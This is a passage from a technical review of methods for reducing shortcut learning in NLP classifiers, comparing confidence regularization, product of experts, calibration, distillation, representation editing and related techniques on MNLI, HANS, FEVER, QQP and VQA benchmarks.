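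The same work reports the method's best result for preserving accuracy. Its broader bias-only model was a BERT model trained on a small sample. With that model, the product of experts lost 3.8 points on MNLI and reweighting lost 3.1, but confidence regularization lost only 0.6, falling from 84.5% to 83.9%. It scored 67.7% on HANS, within a point of the other two methods. On FEVER it rose from 85.6% to 87.9%, and on FEVER-Symmetric from 63.1% to 66.1%. A broad bias-only model therefore need not cause a large loss of accuracy, although the loss on MNLI was no longer zero.

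Utama and colleagues also tested whether the original word-overlap version made BERT better at NLI in general. They took models trained on MNLI and ran them on four other NLI datasets without further training:

- **SICK:** 1.2 points above ordinary BERT, which scored 55.2%
- **SciTail:** 1.4 points above 65.4%
- **RTE:** 0.5 points below 63.6%
- **GLUE diagnostic set:** 0.6 points below 58.6%

The average gain is 0.4 points, compared with 8.0 on HANS. Most of the improvement was specific to the shortcut that the method targeted.

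### Evidence from other groups

In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) reran several earlier debiasing methods with six seeds each and found "significant discrepancies" from the published scores. The HANS gains that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported shrank from 4.4 points to 0.8 for the product of experts and from 7.4 to 3.3 for focal loss. Modarressi and colleagues didn't rerun confidence regularization, but their results are a reason to want its eight-point gain confirmed.

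Later comparison tables can look like independent confirmation even when they repeat published scores. Li and colleagues, for example, list confidence regularization at 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS, but they copied both scores from Utama and colleagues' follow-up.

The variant by Du and colleagues comes closest to confirming the main claim. Over three runs, MNLI accuracy went from 84.2% to 84.4% and FEVER accuracy from 85.1% to 85.5%, while FEVER-Symmetric accuracy rose by 3.9 points on version 1 and 2.6 on version 2. Product of experts gave similar robustness but lost 2.0 points on MNLI and 2.8 on FEVER. Because the variant also learns from hard labels and measures bias differently, its results support the general approach more than the exact method.

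Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented confidence regularization itself, with help from the original researchers, and trained five models per task. They used the small-sample BERT model as the bias-only model. Their results agree with the original ones on word overlap but not on the other shortcuts:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|
| HANS lexical overlap, non-entailment | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |
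| HANS subsequence, non-entailment | 6.5 ± 3.0 | 18.4 ± 5.9 |
| MNLI hard subset | 76.7 ± 0.2 | 76.6 ± 0.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 56.0 ± 2.0 | 56.2 ± 2.0 |

The other debiasing methods in Mendelson and Belinkov's study scored between 60.5% and 62.2% on FEVER-Symmetric, so the test set left room for improvement. The general bias-only model may have been poor at identifying clues in the claim or hypothesis, which the original experiments targeted directly. The standard deviations on lexical overlap are too large for five runs to establish a gain. Mendelson and Belinkov don't report in-distribution accuracy, so their study can't confirm that confidence regularization preserves it.

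The least favourable results come from artificial tasks. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six datasets with planted shortcuts, three from number sequences and three from English sentences. The debiasing methods targeted one of the planted shortcuts, a token that tended to appear with a particular label. They trained BERT with five seeds per method and measured accuracy on data without any planted shortcut.

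On a task that asks which of two sequences starts with the larger number, ordinary BERT scored 94.5%, reweighting and the product of experts both scored 94.0%, and confidence regularization scored 85.5%. When the task was to compare the sums of the first five numbers, ordinary BERT scored 83.0%, reweighting 80.1%, the product of experts 80.8%, and confidence regularization 76.8%. No method did better than chance on the remaining number task. On the three sentence tasks, confidence regularization lowered scores by at most about a point.

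Confidence regularization also left more of the targeted shortcut in place than the other two methods did. In the task of comparing sums, ordinary BERT's predictions agreed with the planted token 98% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. Agreement fell to 59% with confidence regularization and to 50% with either of the other methods. On a commonsense task, agreement was 68% with confidence regularization and 47–48% with the others. This is consistent with the way the targets are scaled, which weakens a cue without neutralising it.

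This setup may have disadvantaged the method in two ways. First, Ravichander and colleagues set β to 0.5 for every example without the planted token, so even those examples had softened targets. Second, BERT's pretraining helps little with comparing strings of random numbers, so the student had to learn these tasks almost from scratch, with much weaker targets than ordinary labels.

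## How did later methods measure bias strength and use it?

The original confidence regularization method gets the bias strength β from a classifier built for one known shortcut and uses it to flatten the teacher's output. Later methods usually estimate bias strength without requiring prior knowledge of the shortcut, and some use the estimate differently.

### A briefly trained model in place of the bias-only model

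The small-sample BERT model behind several of the results above comes from a follow-up by Utama and colleagues, who call their approach self-debiasing. They assumed that a pretrained model learns shortcuts first. To check this, they added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The digit named the correct label in a fixed share of those pairs, between 60% and 90%, and a wrong label in the rest. Early in training, BERT predicted the label named by the digit on nearly every test pair, but its accuracy on pairs with a wrong digit later partly recovered. When the digit was right in 90% of the altered training pairs, BERT's final accuracy was 97.1% on test pairs with the right digit and 61.7% on pairs with a wrong one.

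A model stopped early therefore depends heavily on shortcuts, but it can also be too unsure of itself to be useful. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, so β would hardly differ between examples. Three passes over 2,000 examples produced a much more confident model that still followed the digit. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on a small random sample. For MNLI this is 2,000 examples for three epochs, and for QQP 500 examples for four.
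2. Run this shallow model on the remaining training examples and take its probability for the correct label as β.
3. Train the main model with reweighting, the product of experts or confidence regularization.
4. During that training, gradually flatten the shallow model's output, which Utama and colleagues call annealing.

At step t of T, annealing replaces the shallow model's probabilities b(j) with

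b(j)^α / Σₖ b(k)^α,  α = 1 − (1 − a) · t/T

They set a = 0.8. If the shallow model gives the correct label 0.90 and each other label 0.05, β falls from 0.90 to 0.83 by the end of training. With a teacher that is 98% sure of the correct label, confidence regularization's target for that label rises from 0.44 to 0.52. Even a = 0 would not turn confidence regularization into ordinary training, because β would end at 1/3 for every example in a three-label task.

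Annealing raised confidence regularization's MNLI accuracy from 83.9% to 84.3%, close to ordinary BERT's 84.5%, but lowered its HANS accuracy from 67.7% to 67.1%. On QQP, it raised F1 on duplicates from 83.9 to 85.0 but lowered F1 on the PAWS non-duplicates from 33.1 to 28.7. In both cases, it mostly traded some robustness for accuracy. Annealing worked better with reweighting, raising MNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3% and HANS accuracy from 68.6% to 69.7%, although a one-point change on HANS could easily be chance.

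The shallow model picks up more than one shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models with different seeds and tested them on MNLI's development set. The models scored 79–85% on pairs that a word-overlap classifier got right and 56–59% on pairs it got wrong. For a hypothesis-only classifier, the ranges were 72–77% and 48–50%. Even the lower scores are far above chance, so the shallow model has also learned some of the real task, or other shortcuts. A high β therefore partly marks examples that are simply easy.

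This breadth may have helped on other datasets. BERT trained on MNLI with the shallow model and confidence regularization beat ordinary BERT on all four of the other NLI datasets. Its gains averaged 1.1 points, though three of the four were half a point or less. The version that targeted word overlap gained 0.4 points on average.

The HANS results also include a drop in accuracy that the overall score doesn't show. On lexical-overlap pairs, self-debiasing with confidence regularization raised accuracy on non-entailments from 51.8% to 78.2% but lowered accuracy on true entailments from 96.0% to 81.8%.

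### Word statistics, attributions and early snapshots

Du and colleagues use no bias-only model at all. They combine statistics of the dataset with the behaviour of an ordinary trained model. For each word w and label y, they compute the local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The bias measure is high for words that are both common and tied to one label. The method ranks the words for each label by this measure and treats the top 5% as likely shortcuts. Most of these are function words, negations, numbers and punctuation.

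To find out which words the model relies on, they use integrated gradients. This method starts from an input whose word embeddings are all zero, moves towards the real input in small steps, and adds up how strongly the correct label's probability responds to each word along the way. Their algorithm, LTGR, works as follows:

1. Train a teacher on the hard labels and keep a snapshot from the end of the first epoch.
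2. Find the two words in each example with the highest attributions. Set u = 1 if either is among the top 5%, and u = 0 otherwise.
3. Compare the snapshot with the final teacher. If they predict different labels, set v = 0. Otherwise, v is the cosine similarity between their attributions.
4. Add u and v and rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1. This is the shortcut degree.
5. Flatten the teacher's output with the original scaling formula, using the shortcut degree in place of β.
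6. Train a student of the same architecture, with a weight of 0.8 on the flattened target and 0.2 on the correct label.

The last step gives the correct label a margin over the others even at a shortcut degree of 1, when the flattened target is uniform. With three labels, the combined target is then 0.47 for the correct label and 0.27 for each of the others. Confidence regularization adds no such margin. But the added 0.2 is too little to correct a confident mistake by the teacher. If the flattened target gives a wrong label 0.87 and the correct one 0.10, the combined target gives them 0.70 and 0.28.

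The measure u is crude, since it equals 1 for 51% of MNLI's training examples and 27% of FEVER's. Du and colleagues also don't specify whether the word must rank high for the example's own label. If it can rank high for any label, a "not" in an entailment example also raises the shortcut degree, which softens the target for an example that contradicts the shortcut. The snapshots partly prevent this, because v is 0 if the early model predicted the wrong label because of the "not" and the final model predicts the right one.

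In three runs on MNLI, using either measure, u or v, alone worked nearly as well as using both. HANS accuracy was 57.1% with u, 56.4% with v and 58.0% with both, while MNLI accuracy stayed between 84.3% and 84.4%.

Debiasing can leave much of a shortcut in place even when accuracy doesn't fall, as a test with a planted cue shows. Du and colleagues put a rare quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment pairs, so the mark almost always indicated entailment in training. They then added it to every pair in the hard subset. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, labelled all of these pairs as entailments. After debiasing, it got 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs right, while its ordinary MNLI accuracy went from 82.0% to 82.1%.

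*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler signal, the teacher's confidence. The method treats a training example as biased if the teacher is more than 90% sure of its prediction. It moves part of the correct label's probability to an extra dummy label, with more moved for biased examples, and ignores the dummy label at test time. The student trains on ordinary labels for two epochs, then on the soft ones.

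On FEVER this raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.5%, but on MNLI it lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 81.2%. High confidence is a weak sign of a shortcut, because late in training the FEVER teacher's confidence exceeded 90% on over nine tenths of the ordinary development examples and on about eight tenths of the examples built to defeat the shortcut. The dummy label also doesn't change the relative probabilities of the real labels, since all the remaining probability goes to the correct one. The method can therefore weaken a cue only by moving more probability to the dummy label on some examples than on others, much as reweighting does.

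### When the bias-only model is overconfident

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, ask how accurate β has to be. Their analysis covers the product of experts and related methods, but not confidence regularization. It uses the familiar assumption that, given the label, the shortcut features are independent of the rest of the input. If the labels are equally common, the best possible main model under the product of experts gives label j a probability proportional to

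P(j | whole input) / b(j)

Suppose there are two labels, A and B. The probability of A is 0.85 given the whole input and 0.80 given the shortcut alone. With a calibrated bias-only model, b(A) = 0.80, and the main model gives A a probability of 0.59, which is correct because the rest of the input slightly favours A. With an overconfident bias-only model that puts A at 0.95, the main model gives A only 0.23 and predicts B. That prediction is wrong for the ordinary data, and it also contradicts what the input supports without the shortcut.

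Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems for tasks with two equally common labels, one of which relates the bias-only model's calibration error to the debiased model's robustness. Among examples to which the bias-only model gives a label the same probability, the calibration error is the gap between that probability and the label's true share. Above a threshold, the larger this error is, the less often the debiased model's answers agree with the evidence apart from the shortcut. The threshold depends on how much the shortcut's real strength varies within the group and on how certain the correct labels are. Calibration matters more when labels are uncertain, as they often are in NLI, where people disagree about the answer.

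The other theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy. The debiased model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model assigns that answer a higher probability than it has given the whole input. Overconfidence makes this more common, but calibration can't prevent it entirely. If A has probability 0.70 given the whole input and 0.80 given the shortcut alone, the rest of the input favours B, so a properly debiased model answers B even though A is more likely in-distribution.

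Their remedy, MoCaD, adds one stage to the usual two:

1. Train the bias-only model.
2. Calibrate it. Temperature scaling fits a single temperature for all examples. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities, so it can also change which label comes out on top.
3. Train the main model with the calibrated probabilities and an existing debiasing method.

The table gives their five-run averages, in percent, for the product of experts.

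| Shortcut | Evaluated on | Ordinary BERT | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI | 84.2 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| | HANS | 61.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Hypothesis | MNLI | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| | Hard subset, mismatched | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Unknown (shallow BERT) | MNLI | 84.2 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| | HANS | 61.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
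| Claim | FEVER | 87.1 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |

On MNLI, the in-distribution results match the theory. The word-overlap model and the shallow BERT model were overconfident, and calibrating them recovered most of the lost accuracy in one case and at least about 40% in the other. Calibration made the underconfident hypothesis-only model more confident, and in-distribution accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points. So part of the accuracy loss attributed to the product of experts came from poorly calibrated probabilities.

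The evidence on robustness is weaker. Temperature scaling is the cleaner test because it changes only confidence, but its one-point gain on HANS for word overlap is small next to standard deviations of about three points. Dirichlet calibration gained more, but it also raised the accuracy of the word-overlap model from 54.8% to 69.9%, so better calibration was not the only change. On FEVER, temperature scaling lowered in-distribution accuracy by two points. Xiong and colleagues reasonably leave FEVER out of their test of the second theorem because its training and development sets have different mixes of labels, so the full recovery to 87.1% with Dirichlet calibration provides little evidence for or against the theorem.

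Calibration did not help everywhere. With the learned-mixin, HANS accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.2% under temperature scaling and to 62.7% under Dirichlet calibration. The learned-mixin already adjusts the strength of the bias-only model as it trains, so the theory doesn't cover it. In image classification, the changes were small and inconsistent.

The results cast doubt on how Utama and colleagues choose their shallow model. They look for one that is right 60–70% of the time but more than 90% confident in nearly all its predictions, so it is severely overconfident. Annealing then partly corrects this overconfidence, gradually and by a preset amount. Temperature scaling instead fits the size of the correction to data and applies it from the start.

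For the product of experts with a shallow model, annealing gained 1.2 points on MNLI and lost 1.7 on HANS, while calibration by temperature scaling gained 1.4 on MNLI and 0.9 on HANS. Calibration looks like the better choice, but the unknown-shortcut experiment may have favoured it, because Xiong and colleagues selected models on the test set and used the second-to-last epoch for the calibrated ones.

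The theorems don't apply directly to confidence regularization because it doesn't divide by b. But β sets the method's temperature, so calibrating β first would be an obvious thing to try.

### Blending two teachers

Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, judge each example by comparing two predictions, one that uses the shortcut and one that doesn't. They worked mainly on visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image and can often guess from the question alone. "Tennis", for example, is a good guess for many questions about sports. Their algorithm has five steps:

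1. Train an existing debiasing model that has a separate branch for the shortcut.
2. For each training example, compute its prediction with the shortcut's contribution (the in-distribution teacher) and without it (the out-of-distribution teacher).
3. Compute the loss of each prediction on the correct answer, L_in and L_out.
4. Blend the correct label with the out-of-distribution teacher's prediction:

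   w = L_in / (L_in + L_out),  target = w · (correct label) + (1 − w) · (out-of-distribution prediction)

5. Train a student, which is an ordinary model without the extra branch, on this target.

Suppose the in-distribution teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the out-of-distribution teacher gives it 0.4. Then w is 0.10 and the target for the correct answer is 0.46. If the teachers give it 0.2 and 0.7 instead, w is 0.82 and the target is 0.95. As in confidence regularization, the target is softer when the shortcut helps than when it misleads, but the remaining probability goes to the answers to which a debiased model assigns higher probability.

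Niu and Zhang measured out-of-distribution accuracy on VQA-CP v2, whose common answers differ between training and test, and in-distribution accuracy on VQA v2. An ordinary model scored 39.8% and 63.4% on the two datasets. The learned-mixin with an entropy penalty scored 52.0% and 56.4%, and a student trained with it as the teacher scored 51.3% and 62.1%. The student regained 5.7 of the 7 points of in-distribution accuracy lost through debiasing, while its out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.7 points below the teacher's.

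Distillation again accounts for some of the recovery. A student that learned only from the out-of-distribution teacher reached 59.1% on VQA v2, which accounted for nearly half of the improvement there, and 52.9% on VQA-CP v2. Weighting the two teachers equally for every example gave 64.1% on VQA v2 but only 45.7% on VQA-CP v2, so choosing the weight for each example mattered.

Cheng and colleagues found that students often became more biased than their debiased teachers, especially when the student was much smaller. Transfer worked best between models of similar size. That may be why transfer worked here, since the teacher has the same architecture as the student plus a branch for the shortcut.

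The visual question answering results overstate how well one model does on both kinds of data. Researchers train separate models on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2. VQA v2 is also balanced to weaken the language shortcut, so a debiased model has less to lose there. Niu and Zhang held out part of VQA-CP v2's training data, on which the student scored 63.7% and its learned-mixin teacher 58.4%, but they give no score for an ordinary model on that set.

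Niu and Zhang's experiment on SQuAD is more convincing because it tests the same model in and out of distribution. They trained BERT only on questions whose answer is in the passage's first sentence. On development questions of the same kind, F1 was 86.4 for ordinary BERT, 85.2 for the learned-mixin and 87.0 for the student. On questions with the answer elsewhere, the scores were 16.2, 79.8 and 80.0. This version uses an all-or-nothing weight, so each target is either the correct label or the out-of-distribution teacher's prediction. Niu and Zhang chose whichever of the two kinds of weight worked better with each teacher.

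### Masking the suspected shortcut

Divergence-Based Regularization (DBR), by Li and colleagues, keeps the hard labels and uses the bias strength to decide which inputs to alter:

1. Train BERT normally and use integrated gradients to pick the three most influential words in each example.
2. Train a small bias-only network, for one epoch on a few thousand examples, to predict the label from those three words.
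3. Compute the variance of its output probabilities across the labels and rescale it within each batch to lie between 0 and 1. This is the shortcut degree.
4. Mask the three words with a probability equal to the shortcut degree, drawing again in every epoch.
5. Train a new BERT model on the original example, with a penalty if its output changes when the words are masked.

With p as the output for the original example and p′ as the output for the masked one, the loss is

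loss = −log p(y) + λ · JSD(p, p′)

JSD(p, p′) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ m),  m = (p + p′)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ is 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER. The variance doesn't depend on which label is correct, so a confident mistake by the bias-only network counts as much as a confident success. This would be a serious flaw in confidence regularization, which has to keep targets sharp when the shortcut predicts the wrong label. It does less harm here because every example keeps its full ordinary loss.

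It is less clear what the degree measures. The bias-only network was right on 97% of the MNLI examples that Li and colleagues held out from its training, far above BERT's 84.5% on MNLI's development set. Three surface words can't carry that much information about the label. A more likely explanation is that the word selection leaked the label. The held-out examples came from MNLI's training set, and the model that selected the words had already trained on those examples and their labels. It chose words by how much they supported the correct label.

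Masking can also remove meaning, and the penalty then trains the model to ignore words it needs. Li and colleagues give the example of "excellent" in a film review. When they masked the words in every example, accuracy fell to 83.9% on MNLI and 85.4% on FEVER, and it did not improve on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric. When they masked by shortcut degree, accuracy was 84.5% on MNLI and 86.4% on FEVER, and it rose by 4.1 points on that version of FEVER-Symmetric.

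### Results against each study's own baseline

Each row compares a method with the ordinary training result listed in the same study. Scores are percent accuracy, except for SQuAD, where they are F1.

| Study | Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | shallow model, confidence regularization | MNLI 84.5 → 83.9 | HANS 61.5 → 67.7 |
| Utama and colleagues | the same with annealing | MNLI 84.5 → 84.3 | HANS 61.5 → 67.1 |
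| Utama and colleagues | the same with annealing | FEVER 85.6 → 87.6 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 63.1 → 66.0 |
| Du and colleagues | LTGR | MNLI 84.2 → 84.4 | HANS 52.2 → 58.0 |
| Du and colleagues | LTGR | FEVER 85.1 → 85.5 | FEVER-Symmetric v1 54.0 → 57.9 |
| He, Deng and colleagues | soft label encoding | MNLI 84.5 → 81.2 | HANS 62.4 → 68.1 |
| He, Deng and colleagues | soft label encoding | FEVER 85.6 → 87.5 | FEVER-Symmetric v1 55.1 → 60.3 |
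| Xiong and colleagues | product of experts, temperature scaling, word overlap | MNLI 84.2 → 83.9 | HANS 61.2 → 69.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | product of experts, Dirichlet calibration, word overlap | MNLI 84.2 → 84.1 | HANS 61.2 → 70.7 |
| Niu and Zhang | two teachers, from the learned-mixin | VQA v2 63.4 → 62.1 | VQA-CP v2 39.8 → 51.3 |
| Niu and Zhang | two teachers, from the learned-mixin | SQuAD, first sentence 86.4 → 87.0 | SQuAD, other sentences 16.2 → 80.0 |
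| Li and colleagues | DBR | MNLI 84.5 → 84.5 | HANS 62.4 → 68.6 |
| Li and colleagues | DBR | QQP 91.0 → 90.7 | PAWS 33.5 → 41.8 |

Most comparisons between rows from different studies are invalid. Du and colleagues' 58.0% on HANS is not evidence that their method is worse than the others, because they put a recurrent layer on top of BERT and their ordinary model started about ten points lower. On FEVER, ordinary BERT scored 87.1% in Xiong and colleagues' study and 85.1% in Du and colleagues', a gap larger than most of the gains from debiasing. Scores on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric can't be compared either, because ordinary BERT scores several points higher on version 2.

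Li and colleagues' ranking of methods has similar problems. They evaluate DBR on MNLI's mismatched development set but list it beside published scores that include results on the matched set. DBR also looks better than confidence regularization on MNLI and HANS only because they list the version of confidence regularization that uses a shallow bias-only model. The original version did slightly better than DBR on each, though it had the advantage of being designed with knowledge of the shortcut.

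## Can the cost be avoided by other means than distillation?

If debiasing lowers in-distribution accuracy because it down-weights biased examples, methods that keep every example's full weight and ordinary label should avoid most of the loss. Researchers have tried changing the features a model computes during training, its weights after training, its internal representation, its input at test time, and the way they combine two models' outputs. Some methods lose only a few tenths of a point. One that removes almost all of the shortcut's influence loses far more, mainly because the shortcut was so useful on the ordinary test data.

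### Training a small model alongside the large one

Mixed capacity ensembles stay closest to the earlier methods. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, assume that shortcuts are simpler than the real task. They train a small and a large model together as a product of experts, and the small one takes the place of the bias-only model:

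loss = loss of the product + 0.2 · loss of the small model

The second term makes the loss lower when the small model learns the simple patterns than when the large model does, which leaves the large model to learn the rest. To discourage both models from learning the same patterns, the procedure refits each model's last layer on every batch to predict the label as well as possible from that model's features alone. If both sets of features contained the shortcut, both last layers would use it and the product would count it twice. Training can then lower the loss by removing the shortcut from one of the models. Only the large model is used at test time.

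On MNLI, the large model was BERT-base and the small one was a variant of Decomposable Attention. Over ten runs, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.3% on the mismatched development set, but rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on the hard subset and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS. In 2019, reweighting had already improved HANS accuracy by twice as much with a slightly smaller loss of in-distribution accuracy, although it needed a bias-only model built for word overlap.

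Clark and colleagues stress a different comparison, in which mixed capacity ensembles look much better at keeping accuracy than BERT trained in an ensemble with a ready-made hypothesis-only model. That BERT model's MNLI accuracy was only 76.9%, a loss of 7.4 points. But in the studies by He and colleagues and Utama and colleagues, the plain product of experts lost only 0.2 to 0.8 points against the same shortcut.

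The method doesn't really test whether down-weighting causes the drop in in-distribution accuracy, because the product still shrinks the large model's gradient wherever the small model is right. But it shows that joint training can limit the damage from a broad bias-only model. When Clark and colleagues trained the small model first and froze it, the large model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because the small model had learned much of the real task.

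Some of what the small model learns is also useful out-of-distribution. In visual question answering, for example, it can learn that "How many" questions call for a number. On VQA-CP v2, the large model alone scored 72.7% in-distribution and 66.1% out-of-distribution. Using the small model to rule out answers to which it assigned very low probability raised these scores to 74.0% and 68.4%. Ordinary training gave 77.0% and 57.7%, so the method still lost about three points in-distribution.

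Nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand, but Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using out-of-distribution development data. They used the same weight for every task, so the results are less likely to depend on tuning.

### Mixing in features from examples that contradict the shortcut

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, leave the loss and the labels alone and change the features of biased examples:

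1. Train a very small BERT model normally. Treat the training examples it gets wrong as contradicting the shortcut, and the rest as biased.
2. For each biased example x, randomly pick a contradicting example x′ with the same label.
3. Mix the main model's final representations of the two, h(x) and h(x′):

   z = (1 − λ) · h(x) + λ · h(x′),  with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 0.5

4. Train on z with the ordinary loss and the original hard label.

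On average, three quarters of z comes from the biased example. For instance, a biased entailment pair with high word overlap takes on some features of an entailment pair with less overlap, so overlap becomes a weaker sign of the label. The method also uses contradicting examples as partners repeatedly, which indirectly gives them more influence, much as reweighting does.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs of BERT-base.

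| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 61.9 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 71.9 | 87.1 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 52.7 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 56.9 |

InterpoLated Learning lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points. None of the three drops is more than two standard errors, but accuracy fell all three times, and Korakakis and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reduce it. The product of experts lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1.1 to 1.9 points, about three times as much, and gained less on every out-of-distribution set. This is good evidence that much of its in-distribution drop was avoidable.

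The table also provides an independent test of confidence regularization. The method again nearly preserved accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER it lost 1.3 points, whereas Utama and colleagues had found a gain of 0.6. On PAWS it did much better than in the original experiments, where its overall accuracy was about 42%.

About half of the gain on HANS may not depend on which examples are paired. Mixup, an older technique that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels, reached 69.3% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI. Du and colleagues found a similar result for softened labels when they shuffled the bias scores as a control.

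Average accuracy fell more on a dataset of abusive tweets, from 81.3% to 78.8%, while accuracy on the minority groups rose from 35.6% to 61.2%. Korakakis and colleagues also report out-of-distribution gains for larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, but not those models' in-distribution accuracy. It is hard to explain why ordinary BERT's score on MNLI fell by 43 points, to 41.8%, when they corrupted only 5% of the training labels. The study therefore needs to be replicated before much confidence can be placed in its unusually large gains.

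The method needs no description of the shortcut and no group labels. It works even without the small model. Using the main model's own mistakes after two epochs to identify the contradicting examples gave an accuracy of 84.5% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS.

### Removing the shortcut from a finished model

An intervention after training leaves the training signal completely intact. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tune a language model normally and then discard part of what fine-tuning changed. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply a singular value decomposition to the difference:

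ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term takes the input's component along one direction, vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along another direction, uᵢ. Sun and Troitskii keep only the terms with the largest σᵢ and add them back to the original weights. They hypothesize that fine-tuning puts broadly useful patterns in the strong terms and less consistent ones, such as shortcuts, in the weak terms.

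The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion, on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and QQP. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that contradict it. Keeping the strongest 5–20% of the directions narrowed this gap by 23% to 68%, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract gives a reduction of "up to 5×", but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

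However, they measured accuracy on test sets that balance the groups, which is not in-distribution accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the examples that follow the shortcut and 70% of the others, and truncation changes these figures to 85% and 75%. Balanced accuracy stays at 80%, but if nine tenths of in-distribution examples follow the shortcut, in-distribution accuracy falls from 88% to 84%. Whenever the gap between the groups narrows and balanced accuracy doesn't rise, accuracy on the examples that follow the shortcut must have fallen.

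It is also unclear how selective the truncation is. In a control experiment, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in the training data, and the fine-tuned model relied on it almost entirely. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, accuracy was 51%, compared with 88% before fine-tuning. Keeping 5% of the directions restored accuracy to 87% by undoing most of the fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the improvement on the real datasets may have the same cause. Keeping random directions, or only the weakest, worked less well on CivilComments, so it does matter which directions are kept.

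Truncation itself requires the original weights but no retraining or labels. However, the reported results keep the amount that worked best for each model and dataset, which Sun and Troitskii could identify only by measuring the gap with group labels.

*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), changes a model's internal representation instead of its weights. It concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it toward the ones people prefer. These scores can depend on superficial features such as length. To find the direction for length, Fein and colleagues average the final hidden states for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers and scale the result to a length of one. With p as this direction and h as the hidden state for a new answer, the corrected state is

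h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then computes its score from h′, which has no component along p.

Across five reward models, mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of whether a model ranks the better response first, fell from 70.1% before the intervention to 69.3% after it. Removing the directions for length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty together also gave 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrected models are not inferior, but their statistical test allows a loss of up to five points, which is more than BERT loses under most debiasing methods. RewardBench 2 is also a general benchmark, not held-out data from the reward models' training sets.

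Accuracy did not fall in a test closer to practical use. The reward models selected one of 64 generated answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. After the length correction, the selected answer was right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%, and length had almost no remaining correlation with the score.

Erasing directions with LEACE hurt BERT's performance far more on MNLI, probably because NLI depends on negation and word overlap, while an answer's length has little to do with whether it is correct. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. Even on questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models preferred agreement with a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with correct suggestions.

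The method works only for known biases, and it needs pairs of responses that differ in the unwanted feature. A few hundred prompts can be enough; Fein and colleagues used 293 for one test on open-ended questions.

### Averaging over edited inputs

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and edits its input. An editor produces one version of the text for each possible value of the shortcut, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the model's predictions on these versions.

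One of their tasks is to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of attorneys are men and 95% of paralegals are women. Suppose a biography's other content makes "paralegal" 70% likely. If gender and the other content are independent within each occupation, a model that fits this data gives "paralegal" a probability of 0.11 when the biography is about a man and 0.98 when it is about a woman. The plain average of the two is 0.54. Under this assumption, averaging with equal weights always ranks the biographies correctly, but the probabilities are inaccurate. To recover 0.70, the prediction for each gender must be weighted by that gender's share of the training biographies with similar content, which is 0.32 for men and 0.68 for women.

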